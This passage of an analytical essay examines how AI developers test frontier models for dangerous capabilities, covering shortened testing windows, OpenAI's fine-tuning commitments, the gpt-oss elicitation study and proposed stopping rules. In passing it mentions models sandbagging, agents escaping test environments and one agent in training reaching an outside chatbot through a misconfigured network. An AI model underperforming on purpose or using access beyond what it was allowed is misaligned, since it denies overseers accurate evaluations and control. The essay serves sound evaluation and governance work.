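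That deadline came from a safety policy, not a launch, and the longer interval also benefited Anthropic because it meant fewer rounds of testing. Still, if three extra days noticeably improved an evaluation, a team with only five days in total is probably some way from eliciting its model's best performance.

OpenAI gave reasons for shortening its testing and didn't deny doing so, which is strong evidence that it did. The evidence that the shorter tests produced wrong results is much weaker. Neither newspaper named a dangerous capability that OpenAI had missed, and employees who objected to the rushed GPT-4o tests had expected the model to pass.

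### When a rival releases first

A rival's release affects testing mostly by increasing the number of customers a developer stands to lose through delay. If a competitor launches a better model than Larch on Monday, Larch's developer will lose more customers by testing for another week than it would have the week before. The Financial Times' sources described this kind of pressure in general terms, but did not link a particular rival's launch to a particular shortened test.

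Competition has also changed what developers promise to do when tests find a dangerous capability. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

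The reasoning is that safeguards on one model prevent less harm once attackers can get an unprotected equivalent elsewhere. If criminals can rent a rival to Larch that has no safeguards, blocking hacking requests on Larch will stop few of them and will annoy security professionals.

Critics saw the update as an excuse for lowering standards. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, as saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, argued that competitive pressure, not safety, governs the company's decisions. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology found it useful that companies publish their thinking at all, but worried that they were playing down risks just as their models came closer to posing them. Other experts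 praised the update for its clearer risk categories.

The conditions answer some of this criticism, but the floor they set is relative. If safeguards were scored out of ten, with OpenAI at 8 and a reckless rival at 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and its safeguards would still be "more protective" than the rival's. Any other developer with the same clause could do the same, so the least careful company would set the floor for all of them. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

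The clause doesn't shorten any test, and in the Astra case OpenAI described adding safeguards rather than reducing them. In May 2026 OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The rewrite may change the clause.

Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its unilateral commitment to pause also rests on an argument about rivals. Anthropic describes a collective action problem, because the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing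 ahead".

Anthropic's other reason concerns testing more directly. As GovAI summarises it, the burden of a positive finding under the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. The admission is notable, although Anthropic used it to justify loosening its rules.

In GovAI's analysis, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund also give arguments against the change. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning, whereas a report admitting that the risk is too high while the company proceeds anyway will attract less attention. Other companies may weaken their promises without adopting Anthropic's new reporting. And if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

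Williams and Freund nevertheless came to a more positive view. The old commitment was weaker than many people believed, because it had always contained an escape clause. The first version of the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", and a later one applied whenever any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They preferred that Anthropic be honest about these limits rather than make a promise it would not keep.

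The collective action argument is strongest for a long or open-ended pause. A few more weeks of fine-tuning would set a developer back much less, and the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 suggest that a leading developer can manage a pause that long. Even a company that fully accepts the argument therefore has little reason to give its testers only five days.

### Testing windows in 2026

Outsiders know little about how long developers tested the models they released in 2026. Delaney and colleagues think the period of internal use before release has probably become shorter since GPT-4, but add that its exact length is often unknown. Their recent example is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. METR had access to it for three weeks before release, but OpenAI's own testing may have lasted longer. Comparing those three weeks with GPT-4's six months could therefore exaggerate the decline,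 because the three weeks cover only METR's access, while the six months cover the whole period.

Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, from February 24, 2026, and that the company announced it on April 7, six weeks later. Anthropic released the model only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. Six weeks would have been long enough for the 23 days of work that Larch's final version needs, but the dates alone don't show how much of that time went on testing, or when the final version of Mythos Preview was ready.

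A model can also pose risks well before its launch. Anthropic's employees used Mythos for six weeks before the announcement. Delaney and colleagues point out that internal models often have access to a company's code, training systems and security controls, and sometimes have fewer safety filters than the public version. Tests for what a model or an employee might do inside the company have to finish before staff start using the model. A month of testing before launch comes too late to address those risks if the review before internal use took only a day or two.

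Developers now pay more attention to this earlier stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, internal use and external release as separate stages, each with its own safeguards, and OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from one to the next. Under the February version of its policy, Anthropic had 30 days to publish a discussion of an internal model after determining that the model posed significant extra risks. Staff could therefore use such a model for weeks before outsiders read anything about it. Anthropic has since revised how it handles these updates.

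More dates are available for Astra. OpenAI took 25 days to get from its first warning to a firm finding, which it reached on September 1. Fortune (2026) reports that the rollout began a few days before September 8, so customers started getting Astra within about a week of the finding.

A worrying early result thus gave Astra's testers at least three and a half more weeks, during which OpenAI also worked on safeguards. A reassuring early result would not have given them that time, because under the framework a model that stays below the preset scores may need no further work. Weak early testing can therefore prevent the stronger testing that would have exposed its weakness. Larch's score of 9 is the sort of result that ends the process. Unless the team had planned the extra weeks regardless of the first score, it would not learn that better elicitation could have raised the score to 23.

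### The dates to ask for

Much of this uncertainty would disappear if developers published a handful of dates. These are cheap to supply, because computing systems record when each training run started and stopped, and they reveal little about a company's methods. Suppose Larch's developer provides the following:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 20 | Managers set the launch for June 1 and tell staff |
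| May 1 | Employees start using an early version |
| May 4 | Fine-tuning tests start on that early version |
| May 15 | Fine-tuning tests end |
| May 22 | The final checkpoint (the saved version meant for release) reaches the testers |
| May 29 | Managers give sign-off |
| June 1 | Launch |

The testers had the final checkpoint for one week before sign-off, which is enough time to run the automated exercises and write a report. Any claim that the developer also fine-tuned the final version within that week would need an explanation.

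The fine-tuning ended a week before that checkpoint arrived, so the team fine-tuned a version that customers never got. Testing an earlier version is common and sometimes harmless. When the Financial Times' sources complained that OpenAI tested near-final checkpoints, the company replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the launched models. An assessor can check such a claim by asking for automated scores on both versions. If the early Larch solved 8 exercises and the final one solved 9, the fine-tuning result probably carries over, but if the final one solved 14, the team should repeat the fine-tuning on the final version.

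Fine-tuning itself lasted ten working days. On the timetable above, that is enough time for one training run and a round of expert grading, but not for a second attempt after repairing the data. The assessor should ask whether the team stopped because scores had levelled off or because the final checkpoint was due, and ask to see the scores from each run.

The developer set the launch date two weeks before fine-tuning started. That means little by itself, since companies have to plan advertising and computing capacity in advance. It matters more whether the developer has ever moved a launch because of a test, and whether it had a tested fallback version, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o. Announcing a date publicly before sign-off is more worrying than setting one internally, because the company would have to disappoint customers and explain why if it delayed the launch.

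Sign-off came on a Friday and the launch on the following Monday. If a reviewer had doubts on Friday afternoon, the team could not have run a new test without delaying the launch. The assessor should also ask when the reviewers first received the results, because a month between testing and launch doesn't help a reviewer who gets the report on the last day. Whether reviewers could have delayed the launch is a separate question.

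Employees had used Larch for four weeks before managers signed off. The developer may have reviewed it earlier for internal use. If so, the assessor needs the date of that review and a list of the tests it covered. If there was no earlier review, the sign-off came too late to prevent anything Larch might have done inside the company during those weeks.

Two more dates are worth adding to this timetable: when experts last checked the automated exercises against real attacks (and on which model), and when any close competitor released a model. If a rival launched on May 13 and the team had originally planned to fine-tune until May 29, release pressure is the obvious explanation for stopping on May 15. But large developers launch models so often that some rival's release will fall near almost any date, so the assessor should ask for the testing plan as it stood before the rival's launch.

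## Checking how hard the developer fine-tuned, and why it stopped

Ten working days of fine-tuning could have brought out almost everything Larch can do, or almost nothing. The dates alone wouldn't show whether the team trained it on hundreds of realistic exercises until the scores stopped rising, or on a few dozen easy ones until the final checkpoint was due. To find out, an outsider needs to know what the developer promised, what it trained the model on and how the scores changed. Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI, which made an unusually strong promise and later published a detailed study of its own fine-tuning.

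### OpenAI's promise

In December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* committed the company to testing its models in their "worst known case" form. OpenAI would test base models with carefully designed prompts and "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no safeguards in place. It would repeat the tests as often as needed to catch real changes in ability, including whenever a model's effective computing power more than doubled.

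The document made no exception for models that OpenAI keeps on its own servers. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, the testing team discovers a much better prompting technique and, based on that, forecasts that the next model will reach Critical hacking ability within six months. OpenAI evidently understood in 2023 that a forecast of danger could depend on the testers' methods as much as on the model.

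By April 2025 there was little public sign of the promised tests. The Financial Times article that Goldbach reproduced reported that OpenAI had never published how its newer models, such as o1 and o3-mini, would score after fine-tuning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told the newspaper it was great that OpenAI had set such a high standard, but that "the public deserves to know" if the company was not meeting that standard.

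Adler explained the criticism in more detail in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, which argues that companies underestimate their models' risks if they never test versions trained to show how far a dangerous ability can go. Adler knew of no company except OpenAI that had committed to such tests, and could not tell from OpenAI's public reports whether it was running them. OpenAI could have run tests that it didn't report, though it would have had an obvious reason to mention them once the newspaper asked.

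In the comments on Adler's post, someone whose team helped start this kind of testing in 2022 recalled warning colleagues that the tests would be worse than useless without fine-tuning. The colleagues agreed that fine-tuning would come eventually and settled for weaker techniques "for now". Another commenter objected that the most capable version of a model never exists at release, because people build better scaffolding later. The reply was that companies sometimes already have specialised in-house versions and don't seem to test those either. If Larch's developer has trained a version to find bugs in its own software, it could run the 40 exercises on that version in a day or two, with no new training.

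OpenAI replied to the Financial Times that there was no agreed recipe for fine-tuning, that its methods were the best it could manage, and that it described them openly in its reports. The lack of a recipe is a fair reason for imperfect fine-tuning but a weaker one for reporting no results, especially since methods were even less settled at the time of the 2023 promise.

A few days after the article, OpenAI changed the promise. Under the April 2025 framework, it aims to approximate what the attacker in its threat model could get out of the model. Testers use the highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses, and they adjust the effort to the access the attacker would have. The framework's example is "doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

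The new wording allows OpenAI to classify a closed model without any task-specific fine-tuning, which the 2023 text did not. In the change log, OpenAI describes the passage as giving more detail on elicitation, so a reader who saw only that entry would not learn that a commitment had narrowed.

There is a good argument for the change. A criminal who can reach Larch only through the developer's servers can't retrain it, so a fine-tuned version's score includes ability the criminal can't use. If OpenAI later lets customers fine-tune a model or releases its weights, the framework treats that as a significant change that can lead to a new assessment.

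Fine-tuning a closed model is still useful for other reasons. Somebody might steal the weights. The model might be sandbagging, in which case the framework recommends either elicitation that overcomes the problem or a conservative upper bound. Better scaffolding might also draw out next year what only fine-tuning draws out today. Suppose Larch solves 9 exercises without fine-tuning and 16 with it. Today's customers may not get much beyond 9, but the higher score shows the developer that the model partly has the ability and should be tested again soon.

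### The gpt-oss study

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. The new rule applied to them in full, so the company had to work out before release what an attacker might turn them into. Wallace and colleagues, who did this work at OpenAI, criticised the usual practice of reporting how often the released version of an open-weight model refuses unsafe requests. That rate does not show what an attacker could do with the model after removing the refusals.

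The study used the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had the seven-figure computing budget, machine learning expertise and strong infrastructure, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model's original training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At a rental price of $2 an hour, which is a guess, $1m would buy the attacker 500,000 hours, nearly a quarter of that total.

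The researchers first made a helpful-only model by running an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded complying with unsafe prompts. This brought refusals close to zero without lowering the model's score on a general science benchmark.

The biology training used public and private datasets and included practice with a web browser. For the dataset on errors in laboratory protocols, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 insert mistakes into protocols from the internet and then trained gpt-oss to spot them.

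For hacking, the researchers used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden string. The model had a command line, common hacking tools and a browser. Because many solutions are online, they blocked every site they could find that contained one. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training.

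The biology results were mixed. The table compares the fine-tuned model with expert baselines and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below the High threshold.

| Biology test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about the stages of making a biological weapon | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 63% for a strong individual expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | One point above |
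| ProtocolQA: errors in published protocols | 54% | Below | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below |

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to removing refusals and to the browser. The special training data did not lift the model to expert level at debugging protocols. SecureBio ran four more biology tests. The fine-tuned model did about as well on them as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with browsing.

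Fine-tuning barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. Its score on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error and ended three percentage points below o3's. No model solved any of the five simulated networks without hints. The researchers then tried imitating successful solutions from a stronger model and letting gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps. Neither added more than four points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker can make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would probably be noticed making them on a live system.

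Their explanation is that the model's failures were mostly general. It managed its time badly, misused tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on general tasks of this kind, so some extra hacking practice did not fix these failures.

### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method before release. They received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and an hour of questions and answers with the researchers. OpenAI reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they labelled highly urgent.

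METR (2025) says that it made 17 of the 22 recommendations, and it counts eight of those as implemented and one as partly addressed. OpenAI adopted five of the seven recommendations on elicitation and two of the six on additional tests. It had told the reviewers to suggest only what it could carry out in 14 business days (about three weeks) with data it could get, so they could ask for another training run but not for a laboratory study with novices.

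Much of METR's advice was about ProtocolQA, the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. If a model with o3's scores counted as below High, that rating probably depended heavily on ProtocolQA, though this was easy to miss in OpenAI's documents. METR therefore wanted the fine-tuning to push especially hard on that test. OpenAI added the dataset of deliberately damaged protocols, corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated the models' performance, and reran every model on the corrected version. It also built TroubleshootingBench from protocols that experts had used in their own laboratories and that were not online.

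One of the urgent recommendations that OpenAI rejected was to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria, on the grounds that the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI answered that the test gave a unique signal and that removing it would leave a major gap. This is reasonable, since a test that models still fail is more informative than one they have saturated. It was also convenient, because without ProtocolQA o3 would have scored above the experts on every remaining test in the original set. The new benchmark supports OpenAI's case, since o3 fell short of the experts on that too.

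METR's remaining objection was about the threshold for calling a model High. It asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them or explain how it had set them. Readers of the study can therefore tell that OpenAI tried hard to raise the score, but they don't know what score would have stopped the release.

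### The decision to release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model did not reach High capability in biology or hacking even after fine-tuning. The company then decided that the release would not noticeably advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

New releases from rivals made the second answer easier. SecureBio had compared the fine-tuned model with DeepSeek R1, the best open-weight alternative at the time, and found gpt-oss generally stronger. Partway through the process, two more Chinese models came out, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI found that they came close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. If anything, the comparison overstated gpt-oss's lead, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open-weight models and so underestimated them. They also warned that if each developer only has to show that its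 model is no more than a little better than the last open one, open models can pass a threshold through a series of small steps.

The case for release was reasonable but narrower than the amount of work suggests. The fine-tuning shows fairly well that an attacker using reinforcement learning with the available data would have ended up near o3. Whether o3 itself was safely below the High threshold depends on OpenAI's unpublished criteria. OpenAI had classified ChatGPT agent as High in biology only weeks earlier, so the threshold was close. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training sets were small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws, and that their scaffolds were simpler than some that other researchers had built.

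### Why this model and not the closed ones

The study shows that by the summer of 2025, OpenAI had the people, tools and data to fine-tune a model for dangerous tasks and write up the result. It had also applied the same method to o4-mini, a closed model, and METR's review materials included preliminary results. So a general inability to do the work can't explain why its reports on closed models lacked such results.

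The study shows much less about motives. OpenAI's explanation is that an attacker can retrain gpt-oss but not o3, and its fine-tuning effort fits that exactly. A commercial motive would lead to the same effort. Outside researchers can fine-tune an open-weight model within days of its release, and a company that had missed something would be publicly embarrassed. They can't do this to o3 without OpenAI's help. OpenAI also gives gpt-oss away, so it would have lost prestige and strategic advantage by cancelling the release, but little direct revenue.

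In the stopping model, releasing the weights raises *B*, the developer's loss from missing a danger. If *B* doubled from $250m to $500m with the other invented numbers unchanged, the developer would test for five weeks instead of two, and the chance that a danger exists and testing misses it would fall from 0.098 to 0.034. A company following only its own interest would therefore have tested gpt-oss harder than a closed model, and so would a conscientious one, so closed models are the better place to look for a difference between the two companies.

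### When a team can stop

Larch's developer could answer part of the question by publishing the score after each round of fine-tuning. Suppose the team doubled its training budget three times and tested the model on the 40 exercises each time. The table shows two invented outcomes.

| Spent on fine-tuning | $50,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises solved, rising case | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
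| Exercises solved, flat case | 11 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

In both cases the final score is below the threshold of 20, so a report that gave only the final score would support the same inability claim. But in the rising case each doubling adds two exercises. If that continued, Larch would reach 20 after another one and a half doublings, at a total cost of about $1.1m, which is within the budget that Wallace and colleagues gave their imagined attacker. A team that stops at $400,000 in the rising case has reached its spending limit without finding out what Larch can do.

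A flat curve is more reassuring, but it can also mean that the training material has run out. A model that has seen the same few hundred puzzles many times will stop improving at them whatever its potential. This may be part of why the gpt-oss hacking curve was flat, since the model had 264 challenges to learn from. The team can check by adding new kinds of exercises and seeing whether the score rises. An assessor should also ask whether the team used the 40 test exercises to decide when to stop training. If it did, the final score partly reflects that choice, which is why Wallace and colleagues made it on a separate benchmark.

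Readers could check a developer's claim of thorough fine-tuning if the developer reported the amount and type of training data, the computing power used, the training curve, and the reason for stopping. Reporting these would reveal little, and developers can describe hazardous data in general terms, as OpenAI did.

### When outsiders get higher scores

Another way to judge a developer's elicitation is to compare its score with the score someone else got from the same model on the same tasks. If the other score is much higher, the developer fell short, whatever it says about its effort.

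The clearest example comes from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. On part of it, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR had earlier got 0.51 with Sonnet 3.6. The improvement Anthropic measured between the two models was about a tenth of the gap between the scores that it and METR elicited from Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic noted that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable but did not explain why, though there may be a good technical reason.

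Meta made the tests on which better scaffolding had sharply raised GPT-4 Turbo's score, and it had taken the weak early scores as evidence that models lacked dangerous hacking skills. Its conclusion may have been right for that generation of models, since even the improved score did not demonstrate a dangerous ability. But its argument was wrong and would have failed for a stronger model.

Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of automated AI research, based on single attempts. It later corrected the score to about 0.72 by recalculating it with several attempts per task. Anthropic, by contrast, had once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any one of ten tries, reasoning sensibly that a 10% success rate is usually easy to improve. It later reported single attempts on its AI research tasks.

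These cases show that the gaps can be very large, but not how common large gaps are, because people who try to beat a developer's score and fail rarely publish. Outsiders also have an advantage, since the developer's team works earlier, often on an unfinished model, and outsiders can build on what it learned. A fair estimate would require taking a random sample of published safety scores, giving an independent team the same models and a fixed budget, and reporting every result, including those where the developer did better. Until somebody does this, a known gap is strong evidence about that test but weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

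### What counts as fine-tuning in newer reports

Developers now often test versions of their models with some safeguards removed, which is easy to mistake for task-specific fine-tuning. When SecureBio assessed two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, OpenAI had switched off the biological filter on the service SecureBio used to access them. Switching off the filter did not change the model itself. The checkpoints still scored higher than every human expert on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge.

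System cards can describe turning off a filter, training a helpful-only version and task-specific fine-tuning in similar terms, but only task-specific fine-tuning shows how much better the model could become at the dangerous task. In a test described as "without safeguards" or "helpful-only", refusals probably did not lower the score. To judge the fine-tuning, a reader needs to know what data the developer used, what training it ran, and how the model scored before and after. OpenAI published all of this for gpt-oss, at least in outline.

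The missing fine-tuning step probably mattered little for GPT-5.5's knowledge of biology. A model that already beats the experts on these tests raises suspicion without fine-tuning, and OpenAI had been treating its strongest models as High in biology since 2025. The step matters where a company still claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. For the leading developers, that increasingly means the top thresholds, such as Critical, where a positive finding would also have the worst consequences for the company. Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI could make such a claim about a closed model without any fine-tuned result, and it could close that gap in its rewrite of the framework.

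### Why a test might be weak

If an assessor concludes that Larch's developer fine-tuned too little, the developer may have been protecting its interests, or it may have lacked time, skill or data. It may have thought a fine-tuned version too dangerous to build, or have honestly believed that fine-tuning adds little. The score of 9 supports the same modest conclusion in every case, but the remedy depends on the reason. A company that lacked data needs help, while a company whose judgement was biased towards launching needs somebody else to make the decision.

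Self-interest should push errors in one direction. Say the team made 12 corrections to its set-up after seeing early scores, and 11 of them lowered the score. If each correction were equally likely to raise or lower the score, at least 11 would lower it about 0.3% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence of bias, because some common errors, such as answers leaking onto the web, inflate scores, and correcting them should lower the score. A better comparison is with the company's coding benchmarks, where it wants high scores. If corrections there split evenly, or mostly raised the scores, the pattern is hard to explain innocently.

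In the gpt-oss study, the repair to ProtocolQA lowered scores, while the extra protocol data and stronger scaffolds were attempts to raise them. Making changes in both directions counts in OpenAI's favour, although outside reviewers had asked for several of them and we don't know what the company would have done on its own. Google DeepMind's move from 0.15 to 0.72 is better evidence of good faith, because it made the company's own model look more dangerous.

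A conflict of interest should also make the developer's effort depend on how much a positive finding would hurt it. For example, Larch's developer might fine-tune for one week in March and stop, finish the safeguards that the hacking threshold requires in April, and then fine-tune the next model for five weeks on the same exercises in May. Finishing the safeguards means a positive finding would hurt the developer very little, but it doesn't change how difficult the data is or how dangerous the fine-tuned model would be. One such jump could be a coincidence or the result of a new hire, but the same pattern across several models and thresholds would be hard to explain unless the developer tried less when a finding would hurt it more.

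A developer that stopped fine-tuning Larch only for lack of time can finish in the month after launch if it keeps the model on its own servers, and it has every reason to do so and publish the result. If nobody has run the remaining training a year later, time was not the real obstacle. Even a real shortage of time is only a partial excuse, because the company's managers chose the launch date.

A lack of skill or data is most believable as an explanation when the developer is small. OpenAI's study rules out a general lack of skill at that company, though Wallace and colleagues did lack data for the most advanced hacking. For another company, the assessor can compare the hacking tests with the launch announcement. If the developer gave its model several attempts and an elaborate scaffold to set a coding record, but tested its hacking with one attempt and a bare command line, it knew how to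 do better. If the model's scores are weak everywhere, including where the developer wants to impress customers, lack of skill is a reasonable explanation. Rapid gains after a few days of outside advice would also suggest a lack of skill.

The security argument deserves more weight than it usually gets. A version of Larch trained to break into networks is dangerous to store and to run. Somebody might steal it, or it might escape its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. A developer with this worry should have put its decision in writing before the scores came in, and it should handle its helpful-only models with similar care. It might also ask a government institute with secure facilities to do the training.

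But this worry is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model is harmless. If the team were confident that fine-tuning could not make Larch a capable hacker, it would have little reason to fear the fine-tuned version, so its refusal to build one shows that it thinks a dangerous result is fairly likely. The team can still argue that customers without the weights could never get that far, but it can't reasonably report only that Larch lacks the ability. To be consistent, it should assume that the model would have crossed the threshold and protect the weights accordingly.

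A developer may stop because it honestly believes that fine-tuning adds little. This is the hardest explanation to test, partly because the belief may be correct. The gpt-oss study supports it for hacking, where no additional method raised the score by more than four points. On Larch's 40 exercises, four points would be one or two more solutions, and Larch would need 11 more to reach the threshold. A developer that had seen such results several times could reasonably decide not to spend money on more fine-tuning.

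The same study also shows the limits of the belief. Removing refusals and training the model to browse made a large difference in biology, and the hacking result came from one model and a small set of puzzles. The assessor should ask when the company last measured the gain from fine-tuning, on which model and in which domain. A recent measurement on a similar model makes the belief reasonable. If the only measurement is two generations old or comes from a different kind of task, the team is relying on an assumption that suits the launch schedule.

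The developer's response to an inexpensive outside challenge also indicates how confident it is in its estimate. A team that expects fine-tuning to help the model solve only one or two more exercises should be happy to let an outside group try for two weeks on a secure copy, since it expects the group to fail. A refusal may have other causes, such as the cost of supervising visitors or the fear of leaks. But if the developer turns down every version of the offer, including one in which its own staff run the training to the outsiders' instructions, it is probably less sure of its estimate than it says.

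## Fixing the effort in advance and requiring internal sign-off

A team that has just seen a reassuring score is badly placed to decide how much more testing to do. The developer can settle much of this before it knows the score, including how much fine-tuning to do, when to stop, how close to the threshold is too close, and which safeguards will be ready by then.

### A minimum amount of fine-tuning

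Under the simplest rule, the team commits to fine-tuning the final version of Larch on hacking for at least 20 working days and spending at least $1m on computing power. This keeps the team from stopping early when the first results look good, and managers have to plan the launch around the 20 days. With the stopping model's invented numbers, a five-week minimum would cut the chance of a miss from 0.098 to 0.034, at a net cost to the developer of only about $3.4m.

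A team can still waste $1m by training on the same few dozen puzzles until the model has memorised them, or by repeating runs with trivial changes. The minimum should therefore also cover how many kinds of exercise the team trains on, and compute spent on an earlier version shouldn't count towards it. A tired team may also stop once it has reached its 20 days, because it can then say that it has complied.

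The developer needs to justify the amount of effort it chooses, and the natural basis is the budget of the attacker it worries about. For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget. OpenAI's framework describes the expected quality of elicitation but sets no minimum amount.

### A written stopping rule

After the minimum effort, the team needs a rule for stopping that does not depend on whether it likes the score. It could agree in advance to stop once two successive doublings of the budget have each added no more than one solved exercise. The rule applies equally to a welcome score of 9 and an unwelcome score of 19, which people tend to treat differently when they have no rule to follow.

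Chance can trigger such a rule. Suppose Larch solves each of ten of the 40 exercises only half the time, so its score varies between runs, and another doubling really would add two solved exercises on average. If the team runs the exercises once before the doubling and once after, it will see a gain of one or less about 41% of the time and may conclude that the curve is flat. If it averages ten runs on each side, that happens about 9% of the time. When the rule doesn't fix the number of runs, the team has a good chance of stopping by luck, and a team happy with the low score has little reason to run the test again.

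Somebody also has to apply the rule promptly. In August 2026 OpenAI adopted a stopping rule for a different purpose, monitoring its models during training. When monitoring raises a highest-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On September 20 an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot through a misconfigured part of the network. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the activity stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI may have given the alert a lower priority, in which case the 30-minute limit did not apply.

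Under OpenAI's rule, doubt leads to a pause, so whoever wants to carry on has to produce the evidence. That default is worth copying for capability tests. For Larch, the team would report the threshold as "not ruled out" unless it could show that the scores had levelled off.

### A margin below the threshold

The developer might decide to treat a score of 14 as crossing Larch's threshold of 20 exercises. This allows for attackers who are better at elicitation than the team. It also makes it pointless to argue a score of 21 down to 19, since both are above 14.

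The difficulty is choosing how wide to make the margin. Better scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 66 percentage points, which would be about 26 of Larch's exercises. A margin that wide would exceed the threshold and flag every model, including useless ones. The developer's own history is a more practical basis. If outsiders raised the scores of its last three models by two, four and five exercises within half a year of release, a margin of six is defensible.

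In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it uses "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether to accept a risk, but it gives no figure. It also explains that some tests can help rule out a threshold, although a high score on them does not establish that the model has reached it. This distinction is logically sound, but in practice the extra scrutiny falls mostly on high scores, which the company would rather not have, because a low score can settle the matter. OpenAI partly corrects for this by treating every score as a lower bound and, in some cases, by assuming that a model has crossed a threshold it can't rule out.

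A developer can get around a margin by changing the exercises. If it swaps ten of them for harder ones, a model that would have scored 14 might score 11. It can also choose the margin after seeing how an early checkpoint did. The team should fix the exercises and the margin together in advance, and an assessor should ask how the previous model scores on the new set.

### Safeguards built early

If developers build safeguards early, a positive finding sets them back less, as in the stopping model, so nobody has much reason to hope for a 9.

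Under its framework, OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision. It expects most releases to need few new safeguards because it can reuse those it built for earlier models. Starting early seems to have worked reasonably well for biology, where the company had safeguards running before it had proof that a model had crossed the threshold.

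This approach worked less well for Astra. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. Astra arrived before the update, and OpenAI judged it under the old version. OpenAI then had to keep many Astra workloads paused until it could move them into more secure environments. It could presumably have done some of that engineering earlier, although building Critical-level security for a model that may never need it is expensive. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the bigger test as whether the next version of the framework makes the emergency measures permanent.

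Early safeguards can be mostly written plans, so an assessor can ask when they passed their own tests and compare that date with the date of the first capability score. Early safeguards can also make a company careless about measurement, since it is easy to neglect a test whose result changes nothing. That carelessness does little harm if the safeguards match the model's real ability, but it is dangerous if they match the High threshold and the model is already at Critical.

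### A sample rule

Larch's developer could put most of this on half a page:

> Before anyone scores the final checkpoint, the test team files this plan with the reviewers. The team will fine-tune that checkpoint on hacking for at least 20 working days and with at least $1m of computing. It may then stop if each of the last two doublings of the budget added no more than one solved exercise out of 40, averaged over ten runs. If the best average score is 14 or more, we will apply the safeguards for the threshold of 20. If the team stops for any other reason, including the launch date, it will report the threshold as not ruled out, and we will apply the same safeguards. The team may change the plan only with a written reason, and it will report scores with and without the change.

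Under the rule, if the fine-tuning curve is rising, the score of 17 triggers the safeguards immediately. If the curve is flat, the score of 12 means the team must continue until it has spent $1m, and the model is cleared only if the curve stays flat.

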